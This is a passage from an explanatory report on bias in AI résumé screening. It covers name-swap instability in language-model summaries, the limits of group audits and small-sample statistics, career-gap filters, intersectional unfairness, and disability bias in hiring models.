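| Gemma | Fourth sentence only | 0.71 | 20.6% | 10.2% |
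| Gemma | Whole summary | 0.42 | 8.3% | 4.4% |

When the GPT judge read résumés, it scored some groups slightly higher than others, with Black and Hispanic women averaging 5.66 and white men 5.50. When it read only the fourth sentence, the group averages ranged from 6.28 to 6.32 and did not differ significantly. One likely reason is that the judge could no longer see the names. Yet large swings within individual cases became more common, rising from 5.4% to 14.0%.

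The whole summary produced about as many large swings as the résumé did. The main finding therefore applies to a system that passes on only the evaluative sentence, and including the factual sentences seems to reduce the swings. But in the tenth of cases where the fourth sentence's agency score varied most, 15.2% of whole summaries led to large swings, compared with 7.2% of the same applicants' résumés. The gap was much smaller when GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries (7.8% versus 5.7%). No human recruiters took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether people react to the wording as these models did.

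### How the flip rate works

Eight versions of an application make 28 possible pairs. If $k$ of the eight versions reach the cut-off and the other $8-k$ don't, each passing version forms a mismatched pair with each failing one:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{k(8-k)}{28}$$

If all eight versions pass or all eight fail, the flip rate is zero. If only one version passes ($k = 1$) or only one fails, it is 7/28, or 25%. If two pass, it is 12/28, or 43%. The maximum is 16/28, or 57%, when four pass and four fail.

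Because of that maximum, an average flip rate can make the problem look smaller than it is. The GPT judge's rate of 8.8% is an average over thousands of cases, most of which had no flips. At least one of the eight names would have changed the result in between about 15% and 35% of applications. The share is 15% if the names in every affected case were split evenly between the two results, and 35% if only one name in each affected case got a different result from the rest.

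The flip rate also depends on the cut-off. At cut-offs between 4 and 8, judging by the fourth sentence alone produced far more flips than judging by the whole summary. A cut-off of 1 would produce none, because everyone would pass.

### Why a group audit passes such a tool

Suppose eight applicants each go through a tool under all eight names. Each applicant fails under exactly one name, a different one for each applicant. Every name then passes seven times out of eight, so all the selection rates are 87.5% and every impact ratio is 1.0. But each applicant has a flip rate of 25%.

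Similarly, Gao and colleagues' paired test of GPT-oss-120b showed no significant race gap, although almost 12% of the pairs got different answers. An audit of selection rates would measure only the gap and miss these differences within pairs.

A larger sample helps when a group is too small to measure, but here it only confirms that the averages match. Deployment data can't reveal the instability either, because a real applicant has one name and gets one decision. To detect it, somebody has to run the same application through the tool again.

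Symmetric instability appears to violate counterfactual fairness, a standard Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. This standard requires that a decision about a person would have been the same if that person had belonged to a different group. Nghiem and colleagues test a narrow version of it, because they change the person's name but nothing else about the person's life.

### Which résumés are most fragile?

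Nghiem and colleagues looked for features that predicted a large change in the fourth sentence. They analyzed four models and two measures of wording (agency and subjectivity), which gave eight results for each feature.

Résumés that listed more jobs were more fragile. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of jobs raised the odds of a large change by 17% to 58%, and five of the eight results were statistically significant. A closer match between the résumé and the job lowered the odds in six of the eight analyses. For a given number of jobs, longer résumés were generally more stable. The occupations with the least stable results tended to involve leadership, decision-making or dealing with people.

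A plausible explanation is that a long list of jobs gives the model more choices about what to put in one sentence, and a weak match leaves more room for interpretation. If so, people with varied careers face a higher risk than people who have spent 20 years in one role. But Nghiem and colleagues kept only postings that scored at least 6 out of 10 for similarity to the applicant's latest job, so their results provide little evidence about people changing fields, whose résumés may be the hardest to summarize.

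### Career gaps and unusual work histories

A stable rule can also disadvantage people with unusual careers. For *Hidden Workers* (2021), Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany in January and February 2020. Among employers whose recruiting software ranked or filtered applicants for "middle-skills" jobs, which usually require some training but not a four-year degree, 48% filtered on employment gaps of more than six months. Only 63% of employers had such software, so this was about 30% of all employers surveyed.

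A filter like this rejects applicants regardless of why they stopped working, whether for a difficult pregnancy, a spouse's illness or a military family's move, and a recruiter never sees the application. In the same survey, 88% of employers said their screening excluded qualified candidates for high-skills jobs because they didn't match the exact criteria, and 94% said so for middle-skills jobs.

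An audit by race and sex may not detect the effect of a filter that rejects applicants with employment gaps. If men and women in the applicant pool have gaps equally often, the filter can reject everyone with a gap and still produce an impact ratio of 1.0. If gaps are more common among women, the ratio may fall, but the filter also rejects men with gaps, and comparing the sexes won't identify those men's rejection as a problem.

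The filter is arbitrary if gaps don't predict poor performance, but there is little evidence either way. Employers in the survey believed that applicants with recent experience had better skills. But *BiasLab* (2026), a study of workplace bias in language models, found no published research that directly established whether people with gaps perform as well once hired. Fuller and colleagues report that companies that deliberately hired overlooked workers rated them above their peers on productivity, attendance and four other criteria. These companies were assessing their own hiring decisions, so their ratings may have been generous.

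A language model could penalize a career gap without any explicit rule. NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* (2023) describes research suggesting that maternity-related gaps may cause models to screen out qualified candidates. *MSBA research examines bias in AI résumé screening* (Moone, 2026) describes a master's student's project in which career gaps appeared to lower AI scores. A student project and a study of 2023 models are weak evidence about current tools.

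*BiasLab*, by contrast, found that all ten models it tested favored the view that candidates with gaps do the job as well as others. But it measured opinions, not decisions. Models often base decisions on factors they don't mention, so a favorable opinion of people with gaps doesn't guarantee them a fair score.

A tool's design can determine whether a career gap lowers a candidate's score. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) examines a matching system that ignores dates and continuity of employment, so a gap can't lower the score, and a varied career provides more chances to match the job's requirements. The recruiter or the client may still object to the gap later. D’hert, El Haj and Baert (2025), in *Couldn’t Care Less?*, note that former caregivers often face discrimination when they return to work. Their own experiment compares how professional recruiters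 judge different kinds of career breaks.

### Is arbitrary treatment wrong in itself?

Nghiem and colleagues argue that symmetric instability is harmful even though no group loses overall. A rejected applicant could truthfully say that the same résumé under another name would have won an interview. Equal averages don't resolve this complaint, since they only mean that someone else in the same group benefited by chance. The employer can't justify the difference either, because nothing about the job or the applicant's qualifications explains it.

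One reply is that employers have no general duty to choose well. An employer who interviewed only people who applied on a Tuesday would be foolish, but most of the harm would fall on the employer, and it's hard to say what right the other applicants had to a more sensible process. Many people consider a lottery fair when there are more good candidates than places. On this view, racial discrimination would be wrong even if it were profitable, so irrationality isn't what makes it wrong. A tool that adds or subtracts a point at random doesn't penalize anyone for their race or sex.

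That reply is convincing for one decision by one employer. It is weaker when many employers use the same tool, because an arbitrary criterion can then shut the same person out of a large part of the job market. Such a serious loss needs a justification, and an arbitrary criterion doesn't provide one. Jain and Suriyakumar (2023) argue similarly in *Algorithmic Pluralism* that no set of algorithms should severely limit a person's access to opportunity.

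If repeated exclusion is the main harm, it matters whether a tool's errors are random or fixed. Random errors give an applicant a new chance with each application. A rule against six-month employment gaps rejects the same person every time, so it may be the more serious wrong even though it is more consistent. One proposed remedy is to use several models that are about equally accurate but miss different qualified people, and to pick one at random for each decision so that no one is always rejected.

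An applicant's result could depend on which model, or which version of it, an employer uses. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models reached different final verdicts on 39% of résumés, and GPT-5.1 gave higher scores than GPT-5.2. The three may not be equally accurate, so this doesn't show that all the disagreement is arbitrary.

### Discrimination or noise?

The other reply to Nghiem and colleagues is that the name isn't causing the changes. Language models can give different answers to identical requests, as Ul Haq and colleagues found with GPT-6 Luna, so a score might have changed even if the name had stayed the same.

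This also affects whether a tool violates counterfactual fairness, which in its formal version compares probabilities. For a given résumé, it requires that

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{name A}) = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{name B})$$

A tool that flipped a fair coin for each applicant would meet this condition, even though swapping the name would appear to change the decision half the time. Only changes beyond the tool's ordinary random variation count against it.

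Nghiem and colleagues estimated that noise by running every summary twice under the same name. They set a threshold that only about 5% of these reruns exceeded, then counted how often changing the name shifted the fourth sentence's agency score by more than that. The share was still about 5% for GPT-4o-mini, so the name had almost no effect of its own. It was 8% to 9% for Gemma and 6% to 8% for Llama and Qwen. The large changes raised the score about as often as they lowered it.

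In most cases where changing the name altered the summary, the summary also varied when the name stayed the same. Among cases where at least one name swap exceeded the threshold, 72% to 88% also exceeded it on a rerun with the same name. If the two kinds of instability were unrelated, the overlap would have been about 20%.

The remaining 12% to 28% may not be purely the effect of the name. Eight names allow 28 comparisons between names but only eight between reruns, so a name swap had more chances to exceed the threshold.

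Unlike a rerun, a name swap changes the text of the request, and any small edit might change a model's answer. Nghiem and colleagues address this by showing that swaps within a race caused fewer large changes than swaps between races, and they conclude that the demographic contrast is responsible. But they gave all the names within a race the same surname, so swaps within a race changed only the first name, while swaps between races changed both names. The larger edit, rather than race, could explain the difference. A better control would replace one white man's full name with another's.

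The evidence so far favors the noise explanation for GPT-4o-mini and for most of the fragile cases in the other three models. Changing the name did affect the output of Gemma, Llama and Qwen more than a rerun did, but it isn't clear that race or gender was the reason. The swings in hiring scores are harder to interpret because Nghiem and colleagues didn't compare them with reruns, so some of the 14.0% might have appeared even if all eight versions had carried the same name.

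### A cheap check

Because the two kinds of instability overlap, employers can run a simple test: process the same application twice under the applicant's own name, and send it to a person if the result changes substantially. This requires no invented names or information about the applicant's race or gender. Nghiem and colleagues estimate that it would flag about three-quarters of the high-risk cases.

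That estimate is too optimistic for a single rerun. It counts a case as unstable if a rerun with any of the eight names produced a large change, but a real applicant has only one name. The threshold is defined so that one rerun flags about 5% of cases, while 22% to 29% of cases were name-sensitive, so one rerun could catch at most about a quarter of them. An employer would probably need around eight pairs of runs per application to approach the published figure, though this is still inexpensive for a four-sentence summary. The figure also describes changes in wording, and nobody has shown that the check finds the same share of unstable hiring decisions.

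Recording a detailed score instead of only a pass or fail would make the check more sensitive. When Roy and colleagues added or removed three qualifications, scores from 0 to 100 were the most sensitive in every model, followed by coarser grades and then yes-or-no answers.

Employers can also reduce the instability. Nghiem and colleagues suggest extracting the facts in one step and writing the evaluation in another, with human review of extreme cases. An easier measure suggested by their results is to always include the facts when passing on the evaluative sentence. Removing the name before the model writes the summary would eliminate the name's effect in this experiment, but not the variation between reruns.

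Rerunning a tool won't expose a mistake it makes consistently. A tool that always gives people with career gaps a low score will pass the check every time, as will one that gives everybody a 5. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) therefore sets out separate tests of whether the better of two candidates gets the higher score and whether decisions stay the same when only the presentation of a résumé changes. Some models do well on the first kind of test. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better-qualified candidate in 96% of pairs. But those pairs had a clear right answer, and a swing of a point or two matters most when candidates are nearly equal.

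## Why is bias against small groups hard to detect?

Audits often have too little data on a small group to distinguish bias from chance. A tool can recommend members of a small group at about two-thirds the rate of everyone else without the gap being statistically significant. The problem gets worse when auditors look at combinations such as older Black women, because each added attribute creates more groups with fewer people in each. Many applicants also don't state their race, which makes some groups look smaller than they are. Auditors can compensate by using data from other months or groups, inferring race from surnames, or testing the tool on invented applicants, but each of these methods introduces errors.

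### The same gap in 25 people and in 250

Suppose a tool recommends 580 of 1,000 applicants from a large group and 10 of 25 from a small one. The selection rates are 58% and 40%, so the impact ratio is 0.69, well below the four-fifths benchmark. The pooled selection rate is 590/1,025, or 0.576, and the z-test gives

$$z = \frac{0.40-0.58}{\sqrt{0.576 \times 0.424 \times \left(\dfrac{1}{25}+\dfrac{1}{1000}\right)}} = \frac{-0.18}{0.100} \approx -1.8$$

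That falls short of −1.96, so the gap doesn't count as adverse impact. If the tool had recommended 100 of 250, the impact ratio would be the same but z would be about −5.1.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 1/25 term. Increasing the large group from 1,000 people to a million, at the same selection rate, would move z only from −1.80 to −1.82. A vendor with millions of records may therefore still know very little about a small group.

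Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a bias that exists. The table shows the power of the z-test for small groups of different sizes, assuming the large group's result stays at 580 of 1,000. A true rate of 40% for the small group gives an impact ratio of 0.69, and 46.4% gives exactly 0.8.

| Applicants in the small group | Most recommendations that still give a significant gap | Power if the true rate is 40% | Power if the true rate is 46.4% |
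| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 9 | 42% | 20% |
| 50 | 21 | 67% | 32% |
| 100 | 47 | 94% | 59% |
| 250 | 127 | over 99% | 93% |

With 25 applicants, the test misses even the larger bias more than half the time. If the true ratio is 0.8, reaching 80% power, a common target, takes about 170 applicants. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to calculate such numbers before an audit, including for groups of unequal size.

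Relying on the impact ratio alone, without testing for significance, would make some fair tools look biased by chance. If a fair tool recommended 58% of everyone in the long run, a group of 25 would still get a ratio below 0.8 more than one time in ten.

Bias against a small group is especially hard to detect when most applicants are rejected. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated how many rejections it takes to show that a tool disadvantages a group. If the tool rejects half of all applicants, a group of 10 needs at least nine rejections. If it rejects 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them are rejected, because a fair tool would quite often reject everyone in a much smaller group. By similar reasoning, the minimum is about 72 people for an employer that interviews 10 of 200 applicants.

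Comparing error rates can take far more data than comparing selection rates. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for medical risk models, simulated a 5-point gap between two groups. A test with 500 patients per group detected the gap 9% of the time, and one with 8,000 per group detected it 73% of the time. None of the 78 patient groups in the study's data had 8,000 members. The median group had 308, and the group of uninsured Black patients had 30. Part of the error-rate comparison uses only patients who had the outcome, which reduces the sample further. An audit of how often a hiring tool rejects qualified people would have the same difficulty, because it can use only qualified applicants.

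### Fair by race, fair by gender, unfair to Black women

A tool can treat two races equally and two sexes equally while treating combinations of race and sex very differently. In this invented example, each cell shows how many applicants the tool recommends.

| | Men | Women | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| White | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
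| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Separate audits by race and by gender each find an impact ratio of 1.0. But Black women and white men each have a ratio of 0.67 compared with Black men and white women, a statistically significant gap. If each of these four groups had only 20 people, the same gap could be due to chance, and even an audit by race and gender together would not flag it.

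*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme case in which a program accepts all Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. The paper calls this pattern fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. It can happen without anyone intending it, and Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after ordinary training on real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes follow-up work in which common methods for making models fair often equalized treatment on single attributes but left substantial gaps between groups defined by a combination of attributes.

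In Tan and colleagues' direct comparisons of Singaporean résumés, the gender gap changed direction between ethnic groups, so averaging across the groups would partly cancel it out.

The number of groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. The two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups in the US guidelines make 10 groups. Dividing applicants at age 40 makes 20, and adding disability makes 40. Suppose a job has 2,400 applicants, about the average in the pymetrics records, and that 4% of them are Black, half are women, a quarter are over 40 and a tenth are disabled. If these attributes are unrelated, there are 96 Black applicants, 48 Black women, 12 Black women over 40 and about one who is also disabled.

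With many attributes, checking every combination becomes impractical. Kearns and colleagues showed that searching for a group the tool treats differently is equivalent to a prediction problem. The auditor trains a second model to predict the tool's decisions from protected attributes alone. If the second model does better than always guessing the more common decision, its predictions identify such a group. No known method does this efficiently in every case, but standard learning methods often work. Kearns and colleagues used them on a dataset with 18 protected attributes.

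### How much should a very small group count?

No imperfect tool can be fair to every conceivable group. As Kearns and colleagues point out, the people it misclassified are also a group, and by definition it got all of them wrong. They therefore consider only groups that an auditor can define by protected attributes, and they multiply each group's gap by its size:

$$(\text{group's share of applicants}) \times |\text{group's selection rate} - \text{overall selection rate}| \le \gamma$$

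γ is the largest value the auditor will tolerate. In the 10-of-25 example, the group is 2.4% of applicants and its selection rate is 17.6 points below the overall rate. Multiplying the two gives about 0.004. A group making up half of all applicants would reach the same value with a gap of less than one point.

Kearns and colleagues defend weighting by group size as statistically necessary because estimates for tiny groups are too noisy to use in enforcing fairness. Ferrara and colleagues repeat Gohar and Cheng's objection that this rule may fail to protect small groups even from severe unfairness. The weighting is a sensible guide to where an audit can find reliable evidence, but a poor measure of harm, since an applicant who is treated unfairly loses just as much in a group of 25 as in a group of 500.

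A confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the data, separates the size of a gap from the strength of the evidence for it. For 10 of 25, the 95% interval runs from 37 points below the large group to 1 point above it. For 100 of 250, it runs from 25 to 11 points below. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score based on the end of the interval nearest to zero, which is the part of the gap that chance can't plausibly explain. The group of 250 would score 11 points, and the group of 25 would score zero because its interval includes zero.

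The interval includes both zero and a gap of 37 points, so the question of bias is unresolved. Ferrara and colleagues' method for small groups makes this easier to see. It starts by treating all possible selection rates as equally likely, updates them with the observed counts, and draws many pairs of plausible rates for the two groups. In the 10-of-25 example, the small group's rate is lower in about 96% of the draws. This falls just short of the usual standard, but an auditor who reported "no bias found" would omit that bias is more likely than not. The 96% depends on the starting assumption, and would be lower for an auditor with good reason to expect only small gaps.

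### Minimum counts and missing answers

Auditors often set a minimum count and skip anything below it. Bommasani and colleagues assessed a position in the pymetrics records only if at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They could assess 772 of 1,746 positions for Black applicants, or 44%. As they describe it, the minimum applies to applicants of all races combined, so some of those 772 may still have had very few Black applicants.

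Small group size explains only part of the loss, because even for white applicants, Bommasani and colleagues could assess only 877 positions. About 62% of all applicants had not reported being Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. Employers could decide whether pymetrics asked about race and ethnicity, so data may be missing for entire jobs, and employers that allowed the question may differ from those that didn't. The answer options followed US government categories, although many applicants lived outside the US. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate total adverse impact because they could not count affected applicants who gave no answer or positions they had to exclude.

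US rules now require employers to collect and report less demographic information. On August 21, 2026, the office that oversees federal contractors published a rule ending the collection of disability information from applicants and employees, according to Littler's *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability* (2026). In December, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The EEOC reports covered employees, so they could not have shown whom a hiring tool rejected.

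### False alarms and missed bias

Testing more groups produces more false alarms. If an auditor tests 40 groups at the usual 5% significance level, there will be two false alarms on average even if the tool is completely fair. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%.

If the auditor divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, z must be beyond about 3.2 instead of 1.96 when there are 40 groups. For a group of 25, the gap would then be significant only with six or fewer recommendations, instead of nine or fewer. If the group's true selection rate were 40%, the chance of detecting the gap would drop from 42% to 7%.

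The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Bommasani and colleagues used, is less strict. It ranks the results by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. With $m$ tests, it compares the p-value in position $i$ with

$$\frac{i}{m} \times 0.05$$

The auditor finds the last p-value in the ranking that is at or below its limit, then flags that result and every one before it. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the auditor flags the first three. If every test had the same limit of 0.01, which is 5% divided by five, the auditor would flag only the first. The method is meant to keep false alarms to 5% of the flagged results on average, rather than to prevent them all.

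The choice of correction can greatly change an audit's conclusion. In the pymetrics records, correction reduced the share of positions showing adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%, and on Hispanic applicants from 6.1% to 0.8%. The positions no longer flagged probably include both false alarms and cases of real bias with weak evidence. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for enforcement, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

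Comparing each group with the group that has the highest selection rate also creates false alarms, because that rate is partly due to chance. With four equally large groups and a fair tool, the gap between the highest and lowest rates would appear statistically significant about 20% of the time.

How strict an auditor should be depends on what happens after a group is flagged. If the employer only takes a closer look, a false alarm takes up a few hours of work, while a missed bias could affect applicants for years. If the flag leads to a lawsuit or a rebuilt tool, the evidence should be stronger. An auditor can handle both cases by starting with a loose standard and then retesting the flagged groups with new applicants. The retest needs new data because groups singled out for extreme results usually look less extreme the next time.

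### Pooling months and jobs

The most obvious remedy is to collect data for longer, though the tool keeps rejecting people in the meantime. If 25 members of a small group apply each month, an employer has data on 250 after ten months. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the US guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar uses of the same procedure elsewhere. But pooling over time assumes that the tool, the job and the cut-off stay the same. If the vendor updates the model halfway through, the pooled figure combines results from two different tools.

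Pooling results from different jobs can produce a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, regardless of group. In a large group of 1,000 people, 800 apply for the first job and 200 for the second, so the tool recommends 640 + 40 = 680 of them. In a small group of 25, five apply for the first job and 20 for the second, so it recommends 4 + 4 = 8. The pooled selection rates are 68% for the large group and 32% for the small one, which gives an impact ratio of 32/68, or about 0.47.

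An auditor can avoid this error by calculating how many members of the small group the tool would recommend in each job if it treated everyone alike, then adding up those numbers. Here the expected total is eight, which matches the number it actually recommended. This method works well for combining data from many jobs with few applicants when the bias runs in the same direction in all of them. If a tool favors a group in some jobs and disadvantages it in others, the differences can cancel out.

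### Borrowing from other groups

A statistical model can also estimate a small group's selection rate partly from the results of other groups. A simple version treats the expected rate, $s$, as if it came from $m$ extra applicants. If the tool recommends $k$ of the $n$ real applicants, the adjusted rate is

$$\frac{k + m s}{n + m}$$

The estimate stays close to the expected rate when there are few real applicants and depends mostly on the real results when there are many. This prevents a few lucky or unlucky decisions from producing an extreme figure, and usually makes the estimates more accurate on average.

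The method is least reliable for a group that the tool treats in an unusual way. In the earlier race-and-gender example, each race and each sex has a selection rate of 50%, so a model that uses race and gender separately would predict 50% for Black women too. If the tool recommends 8 of 20 Black women and 12 of 20 Black men, and $m$ is 20, the adjusted rates are 45% and 55%. The impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.82, above the benchmark. With 100 people in each group and the same selection rates, it would rise only to 0.71. The method therefore hides a bias specific to Black women most when there are few of them, which is also when an auditor is most likely to use it.

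### Inferring race from a name and address

When applicants haven't stated their race, an auditor can estimate it. A common US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census data on surnames and neighborhoods. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighborhood. The probability that the applicant is Black is then

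$$\frac{0.4 \times 3}{0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1} = \frac{1.2}{1.8} \approx 0.67$$

If the auditor turns such probabilities into labels, labeling mistakes can hide a gap. Suppose the true selection rates are 40% for Black applicants and 58% for white applicants, but 30% of those labeled Black are white. If the mistakes are unrelated to the tool's decisions, the measured rate for the group labeled Black will be about 45%, and the impact ratio will be 0.78 instead of 0.69. If half of those labeled Black are white, the ratio rises to 0.84 and the tool passes.

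Mistakes in estimating race from surnames and addresses can also exaggerate a gap. The method is most confident about Black applicants who live in mostly Black neighborhoods. If a hiring tool also marks applicants down for something common in those neighborhoods, such as attending a local college, the applicants identified as Black will score lower than Black applicants in general. Surnames are less informative for women who took a spouse's name, so estimates for Black women may be worse than those for Black men. Surnames and addresses can't be used to tell whether someone is disabled.

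Bommasani and colleagues did not infer applicants' race and noted that they had no access to names. An employer usually has both names and addresses, so it could estimate race from them, preferably using each applicant's probability of belonging to each racial group directly instead of assigning each person a label.

### Creating the missing applicants

With a paired test, an auditor doesn't have to wait for a rare group to apply. To find a bias specific to a combination such as Black women, the auditor creates four versions of each résumé, one for each combination of race and sex, then subtracts the race gap among men from the race gap among women. With the selection rates from the earlier race-and-gender example, this is (40 − 60) − (60 − 40), or −40 points, while the average race gap is zero. Measuring this difference as precisely as the average race gap takes about four times as many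 résumés, though running the extra résumés through software costs little.

The tool may not detect the chosen signal, as happened with many of the Native American profiles in Keita and colleagues' study. Some tools, such as the pymetrics games, also have nothing for an auditor to edit. The auditor would have to recruit real players from the group or simulate their play without knowing whether the simulation was realistic.

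### Few examples in the training data

Small groups can also cause a tool to make more mistakes in the first place. Training usually rewards a model for reducing its total number of errors, most of which involve the largest group. Suppose the training data contain 950 people from a large group and 50 from a small one, and the developer can choose between two models:

| | Error rate, large group | Error rate, small group | Total errors |
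| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 10% | 40% | 95 + 20 = 115 |
| Model B | 12% | 16% | 114 + 8 = 122 |

Ordinary training would select model A, which makes fewer mistakes overall but misjudges people in the small group four times as often as people in the large one. The developer may not notice, because a test set with the same proportions as the training data also contains few people from the small group.

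Hiring tools can have much less data than this. If a client of pymetrics supplied the minimum of 50 employees and 4% of them belonged to a particular group, the model would have had two examples from that group. If people in that group tend to show their ability differently, such as through a different career path, the model has almost no chance to learn that. The lack of examples matters little if success looks the same in every group.

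A model's errors on a small group don't always reduce that group's selection rate. A model that has learned little about a group may give most of its members middling scores. Nearly all of them would then pass a lenient cut-off and fail a strict one, whether they are strong or weak candidates.

Developers can add a penalty for gaps between groups during training, but small groups make this difficult too. According to *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, existing methods penalize every observed gap, so a model may lose accuracy by adjusting to random noise in the training data. The study's alternative weakens the penalty when there is little evidence of a real gap. In tests with many small combined groups, it balanced fairness and performance better than the methods it was compared with. However, a real bias against a very small group also produces little evidence, so this method would leave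 much of it in place. More examples from the group would help with both problems.

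## What is known about disabled applicants, older applicants and speakers with other accents?

Most bias tests change the applicant's name, which reveals little about whether someone is disabled, how old they are or how well software understands their speech, so the evidence on these applicants is thinner and often indirect. On average, language models slightly penalize applicants who state a disability. Speech-recognition software makes many more mistakes with deaf speakers than with most others, which could lower their interview scores, though it isn't clear by how much. When asked opinion questions, models tend to favor older workers, but that may not predict how they treat an older person's résumé.

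### Ticking the disability box

*Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test for bias against disabled applicants. According to *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025), that study and others from the period found prejudice against résumés with disability-related additions.

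In their own experiment, Kamruzzaman and Kim studied the application form instead. Large US employers often ask applicants, separately from the résumé, whether they have or have ever had a disability. To test the effect of giving a model the answer, the researchers wrote three profiles with the same name, gender and race. One candidate answered yes, one no, and one declined to answer. The researchers told the model that the candidates had similar qualifications and asked it to select one. The experiment used 320 first names, 16 occupations and about 102,000 samples.

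All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often. The models were small or inexpensive ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B. Declining to answer did not reliably help candidates. Llama 3.2 and Mistral preferred the candidate who declined to the one who disclosed a disability, but GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. Unlike the hidden biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found, this bias sometimes appeared in the stated reasoning. In explaining one choice, Mistral wrote that the man's answer "suggests he has built a career without needing accommodations".

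The experiment shows the direction of the bias more reliably than its size. The candidates differed only in their disability answer, and the models could not declare a tie, so even a slight preference could decide most cases. A screening tool may also never receive these answers, since employers often collect them separately from the résumé.

Wang and colleagues give a better estimate of the size, because their candidates differed in qualifications too. For each of 177 US occupations they generated 100 candidates with varying education, experience, grades and skills, then made eight versions of each résumé, covering every combination of two genders, two races and a yes or no on disability. Each model made 70,800 choices between two different candidates. A regression then separated the effect of each label from the effects of the qualifications:

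$$\log \frac{P(\text{choose } i)}{P(\text{choose } j)} = \beta \times (\text{difference in disability}) + \text{effects of all other differences}$$

For the 20 post-trained models, $\beta$ was −0.066. Since $e^{-0.066}$ is about 0.94, a disabled candidate would win about 48% of the time against an otherwise identical rival. This 6% penalty is roughly what a candidate would lose by having six months less education. The impact ratio of 0.94 is well above the four-fifths benchmark. In the same experiment, women had a 13% advantage and Black candidates had an 8% advantage.

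Some models favored disabled candidates, despite the average penalty across models. The penalty was also larger in occupations that employ more disabled people, which are the ones disabled applicants are most likely to apply for.

Human employers appear to treat disabled applicants much worse than the models do. Wang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of field experiments in which disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses than others, and a US experiment that found 26% fewer. The comparison is rough, because employers were deciding whether to call someone back, while the models had to pick one of two candidates. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also now have successors.

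### Why disability fares worse than race or gender

In ten comparisons of models before and after post-training, Wang and colleagues found that post-training increased the advantages of women and Black candidates but made the disability penalty about two and a half times as large. It made models give qualifications more weight, and this increase was larger for some groups than for others. For a candidate with average qualifications, the increase added 0.140 to the log odds of selection if the candidate was a woman, 0.061 if Black and 0.037 if disabled.

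The training material may explain the difference. Olmo 3's developer publishes the model's training data, so Wang and colleagues could count how often the safety examples in its post-training mentioned each subject. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gap was larger for examples that argued for a group's equal standing, which were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This is a plausible cause, but a count can't establish it. A stronger test would be to retrain the model with more such examples and check whether the penalty shrank.

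The résumés in this experiment indicated disability only as a yes or no, so the results can't show whether the effects of, for example, deafness and diabetes differ. *ABLEIST* (2025) used six models and 2,820 hiring scenarios that varied disability, gender, nationality and caste, and scored the generated text for harms such as tokenism, which means valuing someone as a symbol of diversity. These harms rose sharply when the disabled candidate was also from a marginalized gender or caste. Wang and colleagues found no significant extra effect from combining disability with race or gender. The two results are compatible because a model can describe a candidate in a demeaning way without choosing that candidate less often.

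### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A tool can also disadvantage disabled people even when it has no information about their disabilities. For example, a timed game might infer how fast applicants think from how fast they click. An applicant with a hand tremor will score lower, even if the job is reviewing contracts and involves no fast clicking. Testers can't detect this bias by changing whether an application mentions a disability, because the game doesn't use that information.

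Games don't disadvantage every disabled group, however. *Examining the Use of Game-Based Assessments for Hiring Autistic Job Seekers* (Willis, Powell-Rudy and colleagues, 2021) compared 263 autistic job seekers with 323 college graduates from the general population on games that measured cognitive ability. The two groups performed similarly, with some small differences. The lead author worked for HireVue, which sells such games, but the finding is plausible because the games put little emphasis on social communication. It doesn't apply to people with tremors or low vision, for whom the obstacle is physical.

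Tests of emotional skill are a more obvious risk for autistic applicants. In October 2026, the ACLU (2026), a US civil liberties organization, asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation over a test called Emotify. Applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions, and the ACLU argues that the task closely resembles clinical tests for autism. If so, the test may count as a medical examination, which employers can't require before a conditional job offer. ACLU's *In re Aon Consulting* (2024) makes related accusations about two tests that Aon sells and refers to charges on behalf of an autistic applicant. Aon told Legal Dive that it intends its tools to be fair to everyone. Both complaints are allegations, and neither establishes how many autistic applicants the tests reject.

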